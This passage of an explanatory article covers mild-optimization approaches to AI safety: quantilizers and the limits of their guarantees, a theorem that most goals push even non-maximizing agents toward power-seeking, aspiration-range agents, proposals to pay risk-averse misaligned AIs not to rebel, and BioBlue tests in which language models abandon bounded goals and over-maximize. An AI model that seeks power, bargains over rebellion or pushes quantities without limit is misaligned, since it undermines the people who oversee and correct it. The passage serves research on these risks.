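| 1 (copy the base) | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 1,000 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1 in 10 | −400 |

Keeping a tenth gives the best guarantee here. If a disaster lost 500,000 points or more, the designer would do best to copy the base. Taylor proved that no other method scores higher under the same limit on how much more often than the base it can take any action. Giving a maximizer a penalty for unusual actions doesn't provide the same protection, because it still picks one action, and that action may carry all the hidden harm.

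The loss of performance looks small in the table because good actions are common. If instead one action in 1,000 were a breakthrough worth 1,000 points and the rest still scored from 0 to 100, a maximizer would score 1,000. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth would find the breakthrough only once in 100 choices and average about 104, compared with about 51 for the base. The limit that makes disasters rare also makes the quantilizer unlikely to choose brilliant ideas that people seldom have.

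### Where the guarantee runs out

A quantilizer's safety and usefulness depend on its base distribution. If the people whose behaviour the base describes cause a disaster once in 100 choices, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ may cause one once in 10. If the base includes no good way to do a job, the quantilizer can't choose one.

Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on what the objective leaves out. It holds if the hidden effects of actions are all harmful and the base's average harm is small. But if some common actions have huge hidden benefits that offset the huge hidden harms of others, the base can look harmless on average. The top tenth might contain the harmful actions without the beneficial ones, so in that case only copying the base is sure to be safe. When hidden harms have a known limit, maximizing may be better.

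Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Over 1,000 independent choices, a quantilizer with a one-in-1,000 risk per choice has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster, compared with about 10 per cent for the base. The increase can be larger when choices are linked. If a disaster requires a sequence of five unusual steps and the base takes each with probability 1 in 100, the base completes the sequence once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately can take each with probability 1 in 10, so it may complete the sequence once in 100,000 attempts. Drawing whole five-step plans from the base would limit this to once in a billion attempts, but the quantilizer would then have to rank whole plans, which are far more numerous than single steps.

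MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and LessWrong's overview, *Quantilization*, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Most goals, and most ways of choosing

Alexander Turner and others had proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to stay alive and keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended this result to agents that don't maximize.

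Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer goes right in four of them, because two of the three outcomes are on that side.

A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 favours survival in the two of the six cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both worth at least 3, so it is equally likely to live or die.

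The theorem applies to any rule that one can retarget from a smaller set of outcomes $A$ to a larger set $B$ by rearranging its goal. Let $p(X \mid \theta)$ be the chance that the rule picks something in $X$ when its goal is $\theta$. Suppose that for every goal that favours $A$, there are $n$ rearrangements that favour $B$, and that these never coincide with the rearrangements of another goal. Then among all the rearrangements of any goal,

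$$\#\{\theta : p(B \mid \theta) > p(A \mid \theta)\} \ \ge\ n \times \#\{\theta : p(B \mid \theta) < p(A \mid \theta)\}$$

In the Pac-Man example, $n = 2$. If going right led to 500 times as many outcomes as going left, at least 500 times as many goals would favour going right as going left. Turner and Tadepalli interpret this as a tendency to seek power, since an agent with more power can bring about more outcomes. They prove that the condition holds for maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers, and even for agents that always choose the worst outcome.

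The proofs assume that a satisficer is equally likely to choose any acceptable outcome, whereas Simon's takes the first one it finds. If the Pac-Man satisficer followed Simon's rule and always considered the ghost first, it would die in four of the six cases. The proofs also assume that a quantilizer's base distribution makes every outcome equally likely, while Taylor's proposal relies on a base that makes dangerous actions rare, so the theorem doesn't show that a quantilizer with such a base would seek power.

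The theorem also counts goals without accounting for which ones designers are likely to choose. Designers don't choose an AI's goal by randomly permuting utilities, and the goals they do choose might favour the smaller set of outcomes. An agent that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random also satisfies the theorem, because it survives in two of them. Its "tendency" to survive reflects only the number of outcomes on each side, and it isn't trying to gain anything.

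Limited ability can also prevent an agent from seeking power. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, far more outcomes are available outside the first room than inside it. But DQN, an early deep-learning agent, explores too poorly to learn to leave that room, whatever reward the designer sets. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning methods will be easier to retarget, and so more prone to seek power. They don't know how to apply the theorem to partly observable environments with infinitely many states. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the prediction to trained agents only to the extent that they optimize the reward used in training, which they may not do.

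### Aiming for a range

A threshold sets only a minimum, so a plan that far exceeds it is still acceptable. Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators have worked on agents that aim for a range, which also sets a maximum. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent's goal is to keep the expected total of some quantity within a given interval. For each action, the algorithm calculates the lowest and highest totals the agent could expect afterwards. It then moves the target interval up or down until it fits between them, shrinking it if necessary.

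Suppose the target is 40 to 50. One action leaves totals of 0 to 30 within reach, so the agent would aim for 20 to 30 after taking it. Another leaves 60 to 100 within reach, so the agent would aim for 60 to 70 after taking that one. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected total lies between 40 and 50, and it never has to maximize anything. Usually many mixtures of actions would work, so a designer can add separate safety criteria for choosing among them.

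Satisficing is the special case where the upper end of the range is the highest total the agent could achieve. Even an agent that starts with such a range can later acquire a lower upper limit, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. Armstrong's argument is also weaker against an agent with a range, because handing control to a maximizer of the same quantity would overshoot the range.

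But an expected total can fall within a range even if every possible outcome is far outside it. For example, a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of 4,500 and a 99 per cent chance of nothing has an expected total of 45. An agent that instead maximized its chance of ending up within the range would avoid that gamble, but it would again have a reason to put endless effort into making sure it succeeded.

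The designer also has to choose an aspiration level that the agent can reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that learns by trial and error and changes its behaviour depending on whether it has reached its aspiration level. If the level is too high, the agent's exploration never settles. A designer who overestimates what is achievable could therefore build a satisficer that never stops exploring.

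### Limited appetites

Another approach is to let the AI maximize, but try to make each extra unit of resources worth less to it than the last. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such an AI turned out to have the wrong goals, people could pay it not to rebel.

Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of seizing $1 million and gets nothing if it fails. If it values every dollar equally, it will accept no less than $100,000 to give up the attempt. If its utility is the square root of the money, the attempt is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, the same as a certain $10,000, so it will give up the attempt for any payment above that. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes the related proposal that developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources,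 as long as they haven't caught it behaving dangerously. It argues that refusing would needlessly give the AI a reason to work against them.

Both proposals depend on the form of the AI's goals and allow their content to be wrong. They fail if those goals are insatiable, and developers can't yet reliably check whether they are. An AI that is almost certain to succeed in a rebellion would also demand nearly everything it could seize, however risk-averse it was.

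### Asking language models to hold a level

A developer could also tell an AI to keep a quantity at a set level. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* argues for AI goals of this kind, which resemble the way the body keeps its temperature steady. Such an agent has a limited amount of work to do, and it can start work again when a person changes the target.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models do what such a goal requires. They ran two small 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each per test, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and answered with one or more whole numbers.

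In the simplest test, the model had to keep a level $H$ near a target by choosing how much to add:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + a_t + \Delta_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the amount added, which can't be negative, and $\Delta_t$ is a random whole number from −5 to 3. Without additions, the level falls by 1 per step on average, so adding about 1 per step keeps it steady. The model earned 1 point per unit added, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of distance from the target. A model that started at the target and added 5 units every step would end about 400 units above it, where it would lose about 4,000 points per step while earning 5.

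A second test had two such levels. In a third, the model divided up to 10 units a step between two totals. Each total earned less per unit as it grew, and the model lost points if the totals drifted apart. In the last test, the model harvested a resource that regrows faster when more of it remains. The models received each kind of reward separately, so they had enough information to detect when they were neglecting one.

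Some runs succeeded throughout. In many others, the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then tended to neglect one objective, repeat a fixed pattern of actions, or push a quantity far beyond its target, sometimes by larger and larger amounts. This happened even though the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, was far from full. A later abstract of *BioBlue* reports that these failures occur only with several objectives. It suggests that the models start copying the pattern of their recent actions instead of following the instructions, but does not explain why this happens only with several objectives.

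The objective in these tests was correct, in that the actions that earned the most reward were the ones the researchers wanted. The models therefore lost points when they began maximizing without limit. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the patterns partly by reading the records by hand, and much stronger models have appeared since, so their results don't show how often current models fail in this way. They show that a model can understand a bounded goal, pursue it competently for a while, and then start acting as if more were always better.
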